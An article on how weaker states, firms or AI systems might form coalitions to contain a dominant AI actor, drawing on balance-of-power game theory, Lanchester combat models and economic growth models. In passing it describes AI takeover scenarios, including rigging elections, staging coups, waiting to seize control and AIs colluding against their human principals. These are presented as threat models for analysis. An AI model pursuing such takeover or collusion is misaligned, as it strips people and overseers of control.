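# Coalitions to contain a dominant AI developer or system

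## What a dominant AI actor is and how others could balance it

Artificial intelligence may give one state, company or AI system so large an advantage that nobody else can restrain it. Some proposals for preventing this rely on the weaker actors, who would pool their AI systems, computing power, money and people, slow the strongest actor down, or bargain with it while they still have leverage. The idea draws on international relations theory, which has long dealt with weak states that join forces against strong ones, and on the anthropology of small hunting bands whose members join forces against bullies.

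Here, the leader is the state, company or AI system with the most advanced AI, whose dominance the others want to prevent. The coalition is the set of actors, human or AI, that combine resources to keep the leader from dominating them. Parity is a distribution of power in which no single actor can impose its will on all the others, even if some are stronger than others. A leader has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage once its lead is large enough to let it dominate the world. A leader can be well ahead before it reaches that point, and a coalition has to do most of its work during that period.

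*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion on why a lead in AI would turn into dominance, and finds a two-step argument behind most of the fear. First, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the quality of an actor's AI determines how fast that AI improves, so a small lead widens by itself. Second, the leader uses its research strength to build weapons and defences that nobody can match. People who argue this way usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first step may not be necessary, though. The researcher Kaj Sotala has argued that an AI that never improves itself could still win a decisive advantage if it were good enough at designing weapons or planning campaigns.

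Many experts reject this conclusion. Amadori and colleagues group their views under a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much or even nearly all human work but will not produce a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest. If they are right, the leader will be a very rich country or firm, subject to the usual checks on such actors. Special coalitions are therefore justified only if there is a serious chance that the doctrine is wrong.

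### A state, a company or an AI system in the lead

A state is the actor closest to dominance because it already owns the other instruments of power. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) pointed out that a superpower could combine its AI with secret intelligence, a nuclear arsenal and large financial resources. They thought that even a narrow system that only calculated nuclear war scenarios might find a first strike with a high probability of no retaliation. Amadori and colleagues list other routes to dominance, including missile defences that could undo mutual deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's retaliatory forces, and very large drone swarms. A state with these means could shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Bostrom calls the resulting order a singleton, a world with a single highest-level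 decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

A company has no army and operates under some government's law, so its power starts in the market. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, put the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and complained that universities have little access to systems that grew out of their own research. A company far enough ahead could decide who gets the best AI and on what terms. It is more doubtful that it could overpower a state. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), argued that a government would act against any firm that had become, say, a quarter as powerful as itself, so the firm would have to overtake the government before the government noticed. Turchin and colleagues mention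 a likelier outcome, that a state seizes the company's work and becomes the leader in its place. Alexander's argument assumes that officials can see how strong the firm is, which is harder when the firm doesn't release its best models.

An AI system acting on its own would start without territory or legal standing. Turchin and colleagues retell a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark in which the first superintelligent AI earns money, uses it to become dominant, and then consolidates its power by rigging elections or staging coups in one country after another. In the accounts that Amadori and colleagues collected, such a system either cooperates until it can take over suddenly or gradually receives control from people who find it convenient to hand it over. Those who expect a state to win the race generally assume that its operators can control a superintelligence. If they can't, a coalition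 formed against a government or firm would instead face that government's or firm's AI, and the threats and offers it had prepared for people might not work on the AI.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

Scholars of international relations have names for the ways states respond when one state tries to dominate the rest. Balancing means resisting the stronger actor, either by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by allying with others (external balancing). Catholic Austria balanced externally when it joined the Protestant English and Dutch in the Grand Alliance against Louis XIV of France. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger actor, as Italy did in June 1940 when it entered the war on Germany's side with France already close to defeat. Buck-passing means leaving others to resist the stronger actor. The United States sent supplies but stayed out of the fighting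 in Europe until December 1941, while Britain and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany.

Scholars disagree about how reliably coalitions stop a dominant power. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024) argues that powerful alliances defeated every attempt to dominate Europe by the Habsburgs, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, and Germany, which tried twice. McCallion writes for Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to do less abroad and let regional powers balance one another. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth hold that balancing works under normal competition but stops once a hegemon has established itself, because weaker states then have to side with it. McCallion also notes that no coalition stopped the United States from dominating the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century, because it had no great power for a neighbour and the European powers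 were an ocean away.

Past coalitions had time to try again. The powers that fought Napoleon lost repeatedly and formed new alliances until one of them won. If an AI leader's advantage became decisive within months, its rivals would get no second attempt. Alliances also matter less when two powers are far larger than the rest. McCallion notes that during the Cold War, what the United States and the Soviet Union built at home generally mattered more than which allies they recruited, because no third power was large enough to tip the balance. In 2026, advanced AI belongs mostly to American and Chinese developers, so middle powers (states with real economic or technical weight but no AI industry on that scale) would have to offer something other than size.

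### From hunting bands to AI

The idea that the weak can hold down the strong by acting together also comes from the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Chimpanzees, gorillas, and people in chiefdoms and most states live under dominant individuals, but nomadic foragers tend to live as political equals, at least among the men. Earlier anthropologists explained this equality as an unintended result of circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can accumulate wealth. Boehm thought these explanations too local, since some groups of gardeners and herders are egalitarian too. He proposed that the members keep one another equal on purpose, and called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Boehm (1999) writes in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong", and they have to keep doing it to stay equal.

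*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists the ways groups resist such leaders, in order of severity: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination. Boehm's earlier survey of societies, *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), gives examples of killing. The !Kung of southern Africa might execute "extremely aggressive men". Aboriginal groups in Arnhem Land killed men who tried to dominate them, and the Yaruro of South America killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. Boehm also wrote that killing a would-be ruler is easy when he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Where clans feud, his relatives may take revenge, so killing him is much riskier unless his own clan does it.

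Researchers dispute how far back the pattern goes. Boehm believed that humans lived this way for thousands of generations before hierarchical societies began to appear. *Whither dominance?* (2024) objects that behaviour leaves no fossils and cites research that finds varied social structures in prehistory rather than one egalitarian norm. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) grants that present-day foragers are on the whole more equal than farmers, but points to societies such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, where archaeologists have found signs of slavery. This dispute is secondary for the argument about AI, which depends on the mechanism rather than its age. The size of the groups is a bigger concern. Boehm's cases come from communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, where even the strongest man was only one person and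 members could watch one another daily.

The best-known argument for safety in numbers among AIs dates from OpenAI's founding in December 2015. The new non-profit wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the text reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely". Sam Altman, who co-chaired the organisation with Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones. He expected that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, controlled by the wrong people or by nobody, with nothing to counteract it.

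Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* appeared six days later. He compared the plan to countering a feared monopoly on uranium by mailing every household instructions for a home-made bomb that tends to explode while being built. Spreading AI protects people, he argued, only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. If it goes from weak to superhuman within weeks, many people will never have comparable systems at the same time. If it is hard to control, publishing lets the most careless developer use careful developers' work without stopping to test it. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, came to much the same view in an email to his co-founders, quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as powerful AI came closer, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". In its later *Mission* statement, OpenAI promises to distribute the benefits of advanced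 AI widely, but no longer promises to distribute the AI itself.

Alexander has since withdrawn part of the objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he explained that he and other critics had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone who held it into a leading laboratory. Progress actually takes enormous computing power, so people who download a free model can use it but not improve on it. He estimated that the best downloadable models were about six months behind the best closed ones. Giving AI away is therefore less dangerous than he had feared, but it is also less of a counterweight, because the recipients stay behind the leader and depend on someone else for the next version.

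Altman's picture had a further gap. Many people with AI are not yet a coalition, because nothing commits them to act when one of their number pulls ahead. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green addressed this in 2019. They set apart local solutions to AI safety, which make one system safe, from global ones, which deal with every system anyone might build, and they sorted the global ones into four groups:

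- No AI: a ban, or some other barrier, prevents advanced AI everywhere.
- One AI: the first superintelligent system prevents the creation of any others.
- Many AIs: a net of systems balance one another and act as police against any that tries to take over.
- Humans inside AI: people augment themselves or become parts of the AI system.

Their main variable is how many separate AI systems eventually exist. The proposals for AI coalitions come directly from the third group, which differs from Altman's version in having police to stop a rogue. The three authors left open whether such a net would last, break up in a war between AIs or shrink to a single AI dictatorship.

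In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy to AI. He proposed an AI "Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that, with human help, would band together against any AI that seeks too much power. Although the paper argues that competition will breed selfish AIs, the scheme does not need AIs to be kind, because a selfish agent that cannot rule still has a reason to prevent others from ruling. Boehm's hunters reason the same way. Hendrycks acknowledges that the leader must be weaker than the rest combined. The others also need a way to hurt it. Among humans, a weapon lets a small man defeat a large one, but a robust AI with many copies might have no comparable weak point. AIs that can cooperate against a tyrant can also collude against the people they are meant to serve. Hendrycks thought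 a group of AIs with differing goals would plausibly still be less risky than a single powerful one.

### Adding, subtracting and bargaining

A coalition that wants to contain a leader can increase its own strength, reduce the leader's, or bargain for a share of the leader's strength. The first option includes both forms of balancing. Members may run many AI systems together against a stronger one, pay for a joint project none could afford alone, or try to improve the abilities of the humans involved.

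A coalition can weaken the leader by cutting off resources it needs and cannot easily replace. Turchin and colleagues listed such bottlenecks for a worldwide ban: supercomputers, programmers, technical knowledge, chip factories, internet access and electricity. They considered chip factories the rarest, with around 200 in the world at the time. A coalition could use export controls, sanctions or sabotage to deprive a single actor of these resources. This may take effect late because existing chips keep running. It can also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Turchin and colleagues warned that states facing an AI designed to shut down all its rivals might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

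Bargaining leaves the leader ahead but sets terms for how it uses its lead, for instance by guaranteeing others access to its AI or giving them a veto over certain uses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept a non-proliferation regime in return for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. By then the weaker side has little leverage, and accepting is close to bandwagoning. Actors that negotiate earlier, while the leader still needs their factories or fears their resistance, can ask for more.

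The two main alternatives involve no counterweight to a dominant AI actor. One is to let a single trusted leader win. For example, some people want a group of democracies to get ahead in AI and then use diplomacy to press everyone else not to build their own. The other is a general halt to advanced AI, which Turchin and colleagues thought only a powerful global government could enforce.

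## When the rest outweigh the leader

Hendrycks's condition for a coalition of AIs is that the leader is weaker than the rest combined. He warns that this may not hold, because power and wealth often follow a "long tail" distribution, in which those at the very top have an overwhelming share. He notes that eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half of the world's population.

Knowing that power is very unequal isn't enough to tell whether a coalition can work, because the rest can outweigh the leader in some long-tailed distributions but not in others. Suppose four actors have strengths of 160, 80, 40 and 20, each half as strong as the one before. The leader outweighs the other three by 160 to 140, and adding actors with strengths of 10, 5 and so on never closes the gap. Now suppose the strengths are 120, 60, 40 and 30, so that the last three are a half, a third and a quarter as strong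 as the leader. Those three total 130 and can outweigh the leader, but only if all of them join.

### Who survives when a majority wins

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, built a game-theoretic model of n actors with resources r1, r2, ..., rn, which add up to R. A coalition with more than R/2 wins and can take everything from the actors outside it. A single actor with more than R/2 can do this alone. This is equivalent to Hendrycks's condition, since an actor stronger than the rest combined has more than half of the total.

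Each actor wants more resources but puts its own survival first. Before joining an attack, each one works out what game the survivors will play afterwards and who might be eliminated next. So no actor will help an ally get past R/2, because the ally could then turn on its helpers.

In this model, a threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to redistribute resources so that its members gain and some outsiders lose. The outsiders can respond with a counterthreat, a rival proposal that offers some of the coalition's members a different deal. A counterthreat is viable if those members do at least as well under it as under the threat, and its proposer loses less than it otherwise would.

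An actor's ability to make a viable counterthreat depends on whether anyone needs it. A winning coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from winning, and an actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. By Theorem 1, every actor survives if and only if every actor is essential. An essential actor can always offer to join some losing group and turn it into a winning one. An inessential actor can't do this for any group, so nobody has a reason to save it.

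If five actors have resources of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), the total is 300 and a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The leader can win with any one partner, even one with only 40. The other four hold 180 and can win without the leader, but only if they all stay, because losing even a member with 40 would leave them with 140. Each of the five actors is therefore essential to at least one winning coalition.

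Suppose the leader and one of the 50s threaten one of the 40s. The 40 can offer the leader 30 of its resources, which brings the leader to exactly 150. The leader can't get a better deal from anyone, because no partner would let it go past half, and this one doesn't require a fight. The small state keeps 10 and survives. If the other four threaten the leader, it can save itself in a similar way, since it has to win over only one of them.

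Suppose four actors hold resources of 100, 90, 80 and 10. The total is 280, so a coalition needs more than 140 to win. Any two of the three large actors can win together. The smallest can't turn any of them into a winner, since even the largest reaches only 110 with its help. It also can't protect itself by giving resources to the largest actor, which needs 40 more to reach half the total. The other three can safely divide the smallest actor's resources, since each of them will still be essential afterwards.

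Small actors are sometimes less exposed than this. If three actors have resources of 100, 95 and 10, a majority requires more than 102.5, so each large actor needs a partner, and the smallest actor is as sufficient as the other large one. This is because its resources exceed the gap of 5 between the two large actors. The same test applies to middle powers that face two much larger AI powers. If their combined resources exceed the gap between the two, they can decide which side has a majority. If the gap is wider than that, the larger power already has a majority.

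In the last case, (160, 50, 50, 40), the total is again 300, but the leader has more than half. The other three hold 140 between them, no agreement among them can raise that number, and none of them is essential. A coalition that could have contained the leader at 120 cannot contain it at 160, so the others have to act earlier or find a way to change the shares.

### Why shares keep changing

Actors in the model can survive and still lose resources. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) call a system stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. They use the term resource stability for the stricter condition that shares of resources change only because some economies do better than others. By Theorem 2, a system has resource stability only when one actor holds exactly half of all resources (R/2).

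While the leader has less than half, some winning coalition can always gain by threatening an outsider, which is better off giving up part of its share than being eliminated. Shares therefore keep shifting. The bargaining stops once the leader has exactly half. The others can't win without the leader, because together they have only half. They won't join it in an attack that increases its share, because it would then dominate them, and the leader has no reason to join an attack that doesn't.

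In the first example, the leader goes from 40% to 50% of all resources without a fight. The weaker actors give it resources in exchange for safety instead of combining against it, but the possibility that they will combine stops the leader from demanding more. They survive, but one more unit of resources would let the leader dominate them all. If the actors' resources grow at different rates, as they are likely to in AI, this balance won't last.

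The 1986 model assumes that actors can rely on the agreements they make. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) removed every outside means of enforcing agreements and still found a world in which all states keep their sovereignty, though they called it an abstract one. Wagner (1986) used a different game in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* and showed that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss. He also found that conflict promotes stability. These results make it less likely that survival depends on one convenient assumption, but they don't show that real governments or companies would calculate as well as the actors in the models.

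### What counts as a resource in AI

The model has a single resource that actors can divide as finely as they like and transfer to one another, but an AI actor's strength comes from chips, electricity, money, researchers, trained models and weapons, which don't add up in any obvious way. A country with 5% of the world's computing power and the only factories for a part that every advanced chip needs would matter more to a coalition than a country with 20% of the computing power and nothing else. A coalition could also have most of the world's people and money and still lack an AI good enough to make use of them. Whether the abilities of many weaker AI systems add up at all is a separate empirical question.

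Transfers can also work differently in AI. In the first example, the small state saves itself by giving the leader 30 of its 40 units. A state that hands over chips or money has less afterwards, but one that hands over a copy of a trained model still has the original. If the small state gave the leader a copy of a model worth 30 units, the leader would have 150 units out of a new total of 330. That is less than half, so the transfer would not save the small state. Skilled researchers are hard to transfer because they can refuse to go.

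The actors in the model also know one another's resources. In practice, outsiders can count a company's data centres more easily than they can judge what runs inside them, so a coalition that waits for proof of a majority may act too late.

### Coordination losses and the balance between attack and defence

A coalition of separate governments and companies will use its resources less effectively than a single leader does, because its members take time to agree, duplicate one another's work and hold back their best systems. Let s be the coalition's share of all resources and c the fraction of its strength that it loses in this way. The coalition outweighs the leader if s(1 − c) > 1 − s, or equivalently if s > 1/(2 − c).

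A coalition that loses none of its strength needs 50% of the world's resources to match the leader. One that loses a fifth needs about 56%, and one that loses half needs 67%. In that last case, a leader with just over a third of the world's resources would be stronger than everyone else together. In the example with a leader at 120, the other four have 60% of the total, so they can lose up to a third of their strength and still match the leader.

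An advantage to defence helps the coalition if it only has to hold out. Suppose one unit of strength used in defence can stop d units used in attack. The coalition is then safe if s is greater than 1/(1 + d(1 − c)). The table gives the share the coalition needs for a few values.

| Strength lost in coordination | Attack twice as effective as defence (d = 1/2) | Attack and defence equal (d = 1) | Defence twice as effective as attack (d = 2) |
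|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% | 38% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

These figures are only illustrations, as nobody has measured c or d for a conflict between advanced AI systems. But the two effects can cancel out. If a coalition wastes half its strength but defends twice as well as the leader attacks, the simple majority condition applies again.

Defence helps the leader just as much when the coalition attacks. If d is 2 and the coalition loses nothing in coordination, it needs a third of all resources to hold out but two thirds to disarm the leader by force. Between those two values neither side can defeat the other, which leaves a lot of room for error. If attack is twice as effective as defence, that safe range disappears. Any side with more than a third of all resources can then win by striking first, so both may have a reason to. Turchin and colleagues'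 worry about pre-emptive strikes is most serious in this situation.

The balance between attack and defence can also decide whether a small actor needs a coalition. Today, a country with a few nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike can deter a much larger country on its own. The missile defences and cyberattacks that Amadori and colleagues list as routes to dominance would remove that protection, and the small country's security would again depend on whether others needed it as an ally.

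Geography has the same kind of effect. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) extended their model to countries whose location makes them unequal in attack and defence. They found that only certain countries can act as the "balancer" in stable systems, and their example is Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Distance may matter less among AI actors, because software can reach any opponent connected to a network, but data centres and chip factories still have fixed locations that somebody has to defend.

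### Numbers against quality

A coalition may have more AI systems than the leader, while the leader has better ones. The engineer Frederick Lanchester studied this kind of trade-off between numbers and quality in air combat during the First World War, and his equations are still a standard starting point for military modelling.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose a coalition has A units, each of which destroys a of the leader's units per unit of time. The leader has B units, each of which destroys b of the coalition's. Then:

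dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Because this quantity never changes sign, only one side can reach zero. Lanchester's square law follows: the side with the larger starting value of effectiveness times numbers squared wins. A force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because doubling the numbers quadruples the force's strength. A leader outnumbered ten to one would need units more than a hundred times as effective as the coalition's to win.

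Under the square law, a force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, because the larger side can put several attackers on each opponent while the smaller side must spread its attacks over more opponents. When units can only fight one against one, strength is effectiveness times numbers (the linear law). *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) compares a force whose fighters are 30% better with one that has 20% more of them. The better fighters win under the linear law, because 1.3 is more than 1.2, but the larger force wins under the square law, because 1.2 squared is 1.44.

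Two battles on the American plains show the difference between surrounding a smaller force and attacking it on a narrow front. In 1866, two thousand Sioux under Crazy Horse surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed every one. The next year he attacked a much smaller force with a thousand warriors, but they came up a narrow ravine where only the front ranks could shoot. The defenders, fewer than 40 men with new breech-loading rifles, held out for several hours until the Sioux withdrew. Johnson and MacKay explain that the ravine stopped Crazy Horse from using his numbers.

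The square law is also relevant to whether anyone will join a coalition. Johnson and MacKay calculate that when a force outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by three to one and fights until the enemy is destroyed, each of its soldiers faces a risk of one in three under the linear law but only about one in eighteen under the square law. If an AI coalition could fight under square-law conditions, each new member would make participation much safer for the others, which would weaken the temptation to leave the work to someone else.

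The coalition would also have to fight together. MacKay shows that if an enemy splits a force into N equal parts and fights them one after another, the force's strength falls N-fold. A coalition with units as good as the leader's needs just over half of all units if it fights together, but two thirds if the leader can fight its four equal members one at a time. Under the linear law, fighting together or in turn would make no difference.

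It is doubtful that the square law often describes real fighting. MacKay reports that it fits detailed data from battles such as Kursk rather poorly. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence at the level of whole battles "scant". They note that outcomes on land and in the air more often resemble the linear law, partly because the weaker side tries to avoid being surrounded. The square law applies when every unit can reach the enemy and choose its targets, and these conditions tend not to last.

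An AI coalition might find it hard to create the conditions for the square law. If each member's systems mostly guard its own country's networks, the leader can pick its opponents one at a time. MacKay also describes an exception to the law when a few far superior units face a huge number of weak ones. The superior side always has a target, but the weaker side can't use all its units at once, so the early part of the battle is closer to the linear law even when everyone can aim. A leader with much better AI and thousands of poorly defended systems to attack would be in much the same position. The coalition therefore shouldn't count on the square law when the gap in quality is large, which is when it would need the law most.

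In *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018) extended Lanchester's two-sided model to any number of sides, each of which decides how to divide its fire among the others. They call a side dominant if it can defeat an alliance of all the others, and they derived the exact condition for this. When all units are equally effective, a side is dominant if it has a majority of all the units. If the leader's units are q times as effective as everyone else's, it is dominant if √q times its number of units is more than the number all the other sides have combined. With units four times as effective, for example, it can beat a coalition of up to twice its size.

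In the same work, the best order of attack for a dominant side begins with the opponent for which the product of two kill rates is highest, the dominant side's rate against that opponent and the opponent's rate against it. Coalition members that are both dangerous and easy to destroy would therefore be the first targets, and the others would have good reason to help defend them.

When no side in this model is dominant, each has a strong incentive to balance even without an alliance. As soon as one comes close to dominance, the others do best to turn more of their fire on it. *Lanchester Model for Three-Way Combat* (Grass, Kress and colleagues, 2017) shows that when three sides each commit to a fixed division of their fire, for some starting strengths one side can't win whatever it does, but its choice of target decides which of the other two will.

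In the combat model of Kress and colleagues, where each side can only choose whom to attack, keeping the leader from winning doesn't save the coalition. If no side is dominant, the fighting continues until every force is worn down to nothing. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, when nobody holds a majority, an essential actor can instead give up resources to end a threat, and if all the actors are essential, they all survive.

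## How growth and copying change the balance

Niou and Ordeshook's majority condition compares what actors hold at one moment. AI actors grow fast and at different rates, so a leader that the others outweigh today could hold a majority in a few years without taking anything from anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a country might do this through economic growth alone, without war or breaches of international norms.

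### Growth that favours the largest economy

In recent history countries have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

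He uses a hyperbolic growth equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation solves dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate at any moment is kY, and an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.001 a year, the leader starts with an output of 40, and three rivals start with 20 each. At first, the leader grows by 4% a year and each rival by 2%. After 15 years, the leader has 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, and each rival has 20/(1 − 0.3) = 28.6, or 86 in total. If the rivals had traded freely from the start and grown as a single economy of 60, they would have 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600.

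| Year | Leader | Three separate rivals, total | Leader's share against separate rivals | The same rivals as one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 10 | 67 | 75 | 47% | 150 |
| 12.5 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 240 |
| 15 | 100 | 86 | 54% | 600 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 67% | no finite value |
| 24 | 1,000 | 115 | 90% | no finite value |

The bloc's output becomes infinite shortly before year 17 and the leader's at year 25, so the equation can only describe growth until some physical limit slows it down.

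The three rivals can still outgrow the leader if they merge before year 12.5, when it reaches half of all output, the same threshold as in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Merging in year 12 would give them 79 to the leader's 77, but by year 13 they would have 81 to its 83 and never catch up. A bloc that wastes a fifth of its output through poor coordination has to form earlier, by about year 7. The leader can also stop the rivals from outgrowing it by trading with one of them, because that pair would start with 60 against the other two's 40.

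### Trade, dependence and precedent

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it kept that share while growth took off, and all other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks whichever country leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A quarter can't grow eightfold, but he estimates that a comparable jump would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could outgrow everyone else as a bloc. An alliance formed to contain one leader could therefore become dominant itself.

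No country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and its ability to stop trading would help it demand terms of trade that preserve its lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually. An economy that doubles every year or faster would soon make up for a temporary loss of output.

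This answer assumes that a break in trade hurts all partners equally. If an outsider makes a part that the leader can't replace, the break reduces the leader's output more than everyone else's. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts China's exposure to shocks in the chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. China would therefore have much more to fear from a break in trade if it became the leader than the United States would in the same position.

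Davidson also considers whether would-be winners might hold back for fear of setting a precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody starts, just as the actors in Niou and Ordeshook's model refuse to help an ally gain more than half of all resources. Davidson doubts this fear would be enough. A shared ideology could hold the winning bloc together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The fear should therefore restrain a loose alliance more than a country.

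### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others. Those behind can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades this way, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used per answer. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

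To prevent all this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. That would make the country poorer in the short run and might hand customers to a foreign competitor. Davidson also points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. He expects American AI systems to teach German workers in German factories to build new machines, including robots that build more robots, so the new industry would grow up in Germany. He leaves open the possibility that American companies might still end up owning that industry, or might instruct their AIs not to help customers copy anything.

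He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it has more than half of world output and makes a determined, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He can imagine two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AIs to run the country's economy, or the United States and its allies could extend their current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

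Even then the lead might be temporary, because a country that reaches the limits of technology stops growing and the others can catch up. The leading country could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would be far richer than any country confined to one planet. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, especially if the others anticipated the attempt.

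A company faces a harder task, which Forethought illustrates with rough numbers. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world combined, roughly $400 trillion. If it bought $1 trillion of machines that could double in number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AI can do all human work, so passing $400 trillion would take nearly nine years. He later added that AI might have improved much further by the time a company tried this, which would make faster doubling more plausible. Throughout this period, the company would also have to keep its government from intervening.

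### How much a lead of a few months is worth

Followers need time to copy the leader, and they may not have it if a lead in automated AI research widens by itself, as many of the experts surveyed by Amadori and colleagues fear. Davidson's scenario for a company begins the same way, but he treats the resulting monopoly as lasting only until a second company automates its research too.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader finishes before a rival a few months behind has begun. If it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff lasting months could end either way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic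 advantage*, that even a gradual takeoff can let one project win, because a lead of the same number of months contains more new technology when progress speeds up.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall far behind in strength, so the speed of progress matters as much as the lag. Suppose a follower copies well enough to stay exactly seven months behind. If the leader's abilities double every year, the leader is 1.5 times as strong as the follower. If they double every three months, it is five times as strong, and if they double every month, 128 times. These multiples are inexact because nobody has a precise unit of ability.

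Faster research also has limits that could help the followers. Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and chip factories take years to build. A follower that steals the leader's automated researcher also gains much of its speed, if the follower has the chips to run it.

### Reasons to act before the leader has a majority

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force against one that was pulling ahead. Niou and Ordeshook studied this in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* (1987), which extends their model to two periods, between which actors' resources grow at different rates. Each actor works out what will happen in the second period before choosing what to do in the first. If one actor will have a majority of the resources by the second period, the others have a reason to act, by war or other means, while they can still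 win.

In the example with resources of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), suppose the leader's resources will double by the second period and nobody else's will grow. The leader will then have 240 out of 420, enough to defeat the other four even if they unite. Today the four still hold 180 against its 120 and could win a war if they all took part.

They don't need to fight, though. If the leader hands over 20 units now, it will start with 100 and grow to 200, while the others will have 200 between them. Holding exactly half is enough, in the model, for everyone to survive. The coalition could also slow the leader. If the leader grows by 50% instead of 100%, it reaches 180, which is again half the total. Either settlement is better for the leader than losing a war to a stronger coalition.

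A settlement of this kind lasts only as long as the growth it was designed for. Another period of fast growth would give the leader a majority, and since nobody can enforce a dominant actor's promises, the others would need new concessions before then. The actors in the example also know exactly how fast each of them will grow. A real coalition may overestimate the leader's growth and start an unnecessary war, or underestimate it and wait too long, which gives the leader a reason to make its growth look slower than it is.

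### Who has the computing power

In late 2026, the United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% everywhere else. If compute were the only resource and the United States acted as one, no coalition of other countries could outweigh it. Together they have 28%, which is less than the third they would need to hold out even if defence were twice as effective as attack.

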